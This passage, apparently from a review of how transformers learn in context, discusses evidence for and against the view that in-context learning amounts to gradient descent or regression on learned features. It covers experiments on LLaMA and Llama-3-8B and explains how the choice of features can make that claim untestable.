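Changing the order of the demonstrations provides a stronger test. A gradient step on all the demonstrations at once gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers depend on the order. Dai and colleagues' version of fine-tuning takes the examples one at a time, so it could depend on the order too. Shen and colleagues therefore also tried stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a widely used variant. Across ten orders of eight news demonstrations, LLaMA's output probabilities varied much more when the demonstrations were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them with either method. This result,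 like the order effect that Kossen and colleagues found, counts against the strongest form of the minimum-norm claim. However, a network that approximates a regression could still be sensitive to order if its approximation were less accurate for some positions than for others.

Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also less accurate than prompting in most comparisons. On AGNews, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512.

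The comparison does not closely match either version of the gradient-descent claim. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which encourages overfitting, while Dai and colleagues had proposed a single pass. Shen and colleagues also tried updating only the value matrix of one layer, but they couldn't search all possible parts of the model. Even a full search would not have included a small linear rule whose weights exist only in the model's activations. They reasonably conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

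### Regression on learned features

A more flexible form of the regression account is feature regression, which von Oswald and colleagues' construction already allowed for. The model fits a linear rule to a list of features φ(x) instead of to the raw input x:

y = w · φ(x)

No rule of the form y = wx fits the demonstrations 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, but with the features (1, x, x²) the weights (0, 0, 1) fit them exactly. A language model might similarly turn each film review in its prompt into a vector in which one direction measures approval, then fit a rule to the vectors and labels.

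Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, provide the clearest evidence that a transformer can learn to do regression on features of its inputs. They computed the features of 20-dimensional inputs with a small random neural network, kept fixed throughout training, and drew a new w for each prompt. A 12-layer transformer trained on these prompts came close to the best possible ridge regression on the features. It also did so with 80 features and only 41 pairs per prompt, where the problem is always underdetermined. As with linear rules, any accurate network would be expected to match ridge regression in this way.

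The evidence from inside the network is more informative. Probes recovered the features best from the lower layers, and recovered the ridge prediction steadily better towards the top. Guo and colleagues then detached the upper layers and gave them ordinary linear regression problems without the features. They trained a one-layer transformer to convert the inputs into a format suitable for the upper layers. The combination was nearly optimal, although a one-layer transformer trained alone on the same problems did no better than guessing. The upper layers must therefore have contained a general method for linear regression.

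Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* that attention can compute both the features and the fit. They set the weights by hand so that the attention layers multiply entries of the prompt together, which computes 1, x, x² and higher powers of x exactly. A similar construction gives splines, curves made of polynomial pieces. A final layer of linear attention then approximates least squares.

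Like the single layers in the gradient-descent theory, that last layer uses the same matrix for every prompt, so the construction doesn't produce the minimum-norm fit from a few demonstrations. Hsu and colleagues also trained transformers on random polynomials of degree 4 and found that the error fell with longer prompts and more training data, in line with their bounds. They didn't test whether the trained networks used the constructed weights. Neither their study nor Guo and colleagues' study included a language model.

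### A small subspace in Llama

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) connect regression theory to experiments on a language model. In their theory, all tasks lie in an r-dimensional subspace, where r is much smaller than the input dimension d. They prove that the ridge prediction splits exactly into a regression on the r relevant coordinates and a leakage term from the others. From this they hypothesize that a language model's information about a task should be concentrated in a few directions.

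A model that had learned the subspace would apply the smallest-weights principle only to the relevant coordinates, instead of using the ordinary minimum-norm fit. The same was true in the earlier example, where every rule was a multiple of (2, 1).

For the experiment, Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 demonstrations of relations such as country and capital. They made corrupted versions in which the demonstrations no longer showed a consistent relation, for example by shuffling the answers. At layer 30, they selected about 70 of the residual stream's 4,096 directions by how strongly they varied with the target outputs. They then copied parts of the vector from the intact prompt into the corrupted one:

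| Part copied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| All 4,096 directions | 65.5% |
| The 73 selected directions | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 directions | 40.0% |

The intact prompt gave 66.0%. In a further test, copying the selected directions from a prompt for a different relation made the model give that relation's answer 58.8% of the time. Copying the same number of random directions did so 2.3% of the time.

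The selected directions affect the answer, but they may contain the answer itself rather than a fitted rule. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and in the main test both prompts ended in the same query. If the model had already computed "Paris" from the intact prompt by that layer, copying the directions for "Paris" would restore the right answer without transferring any knowledge of the relation. Copying the directions to a prompt with a different country would distinguish the two possibilities, as the earlier tests of task vectors did. Even a positive result would not show that the model does regression, since a compact representation of the task would also fit the recognition view. Tang and colleagues say that their theory doesn't prove how a transformer learns in context.

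### How the choice of features can make the claim untestable

The answer that feature regression predicts depends heavily on the features. After the single demonstration 2 → 4, the minimum-norm fit gives these predictions for the query 3:

| Features | Prediction |
|---|---|
| x | 6 |
| 1, x | 5.6 |
| x² | 9 |
| 1, x, x² | 8.19 |
| x³ | 13.5 |

If researchers can choose the features after seeing the model's answers, they can explain any answer as regression. Suppose a model reproduces every demonstrated output, and the only feature is the model's own answer to each input. The minimum-norm weight is then 1, and the regression matches the model on every query. The final layer of a language model nearly provides such features, because the model's token scores are a linear function of its last hidden vector.

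The claim becomes testable if researchers fix the features before they look at the answers and use the same features for every prompt. A natural choice is the model's internal vector for each text. In Llama-3-8B these vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so a regression on 16 demonstrations is always underdetermined, and the minimum-norm fit gives a definite prediction. But researchers must also choose the layer, the token position and the scale of each coordinate, and each choice affects the prediction. Xiong and colleagues came close to such a test when they found that a prototype rule matched the models' answers better than a Kalman filter, a form of full regression.

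Minimum-norm and ridge predictions are both linear in the demonstrated outputs, whatever the features, as long as the features depend only on the inputs. Doubling every output in the prompt must therefore double the answer. With labels of +1 and −1, flipping every label must reverse the sign of every score, and so every answer. In Wei and colleagues' flipped-label experiments, small models hardly changed their answers, which rules out this form of feature regression for them on those tasks. Even text-davinci-002 did not reverse all of its answers.

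A defender of the minimum-norm account could measure the distance of the weights from a starting rule that favors the usual meaning of the labels, instead of from zero. This would explain the incomplete reversals. It can still be tested, because for a fixed set of inputs, the average of the scores before and after flipping the labels must be the same whichever labels the prompt contained. If the features can also depend on the labels, the average no longer has to stay the same.
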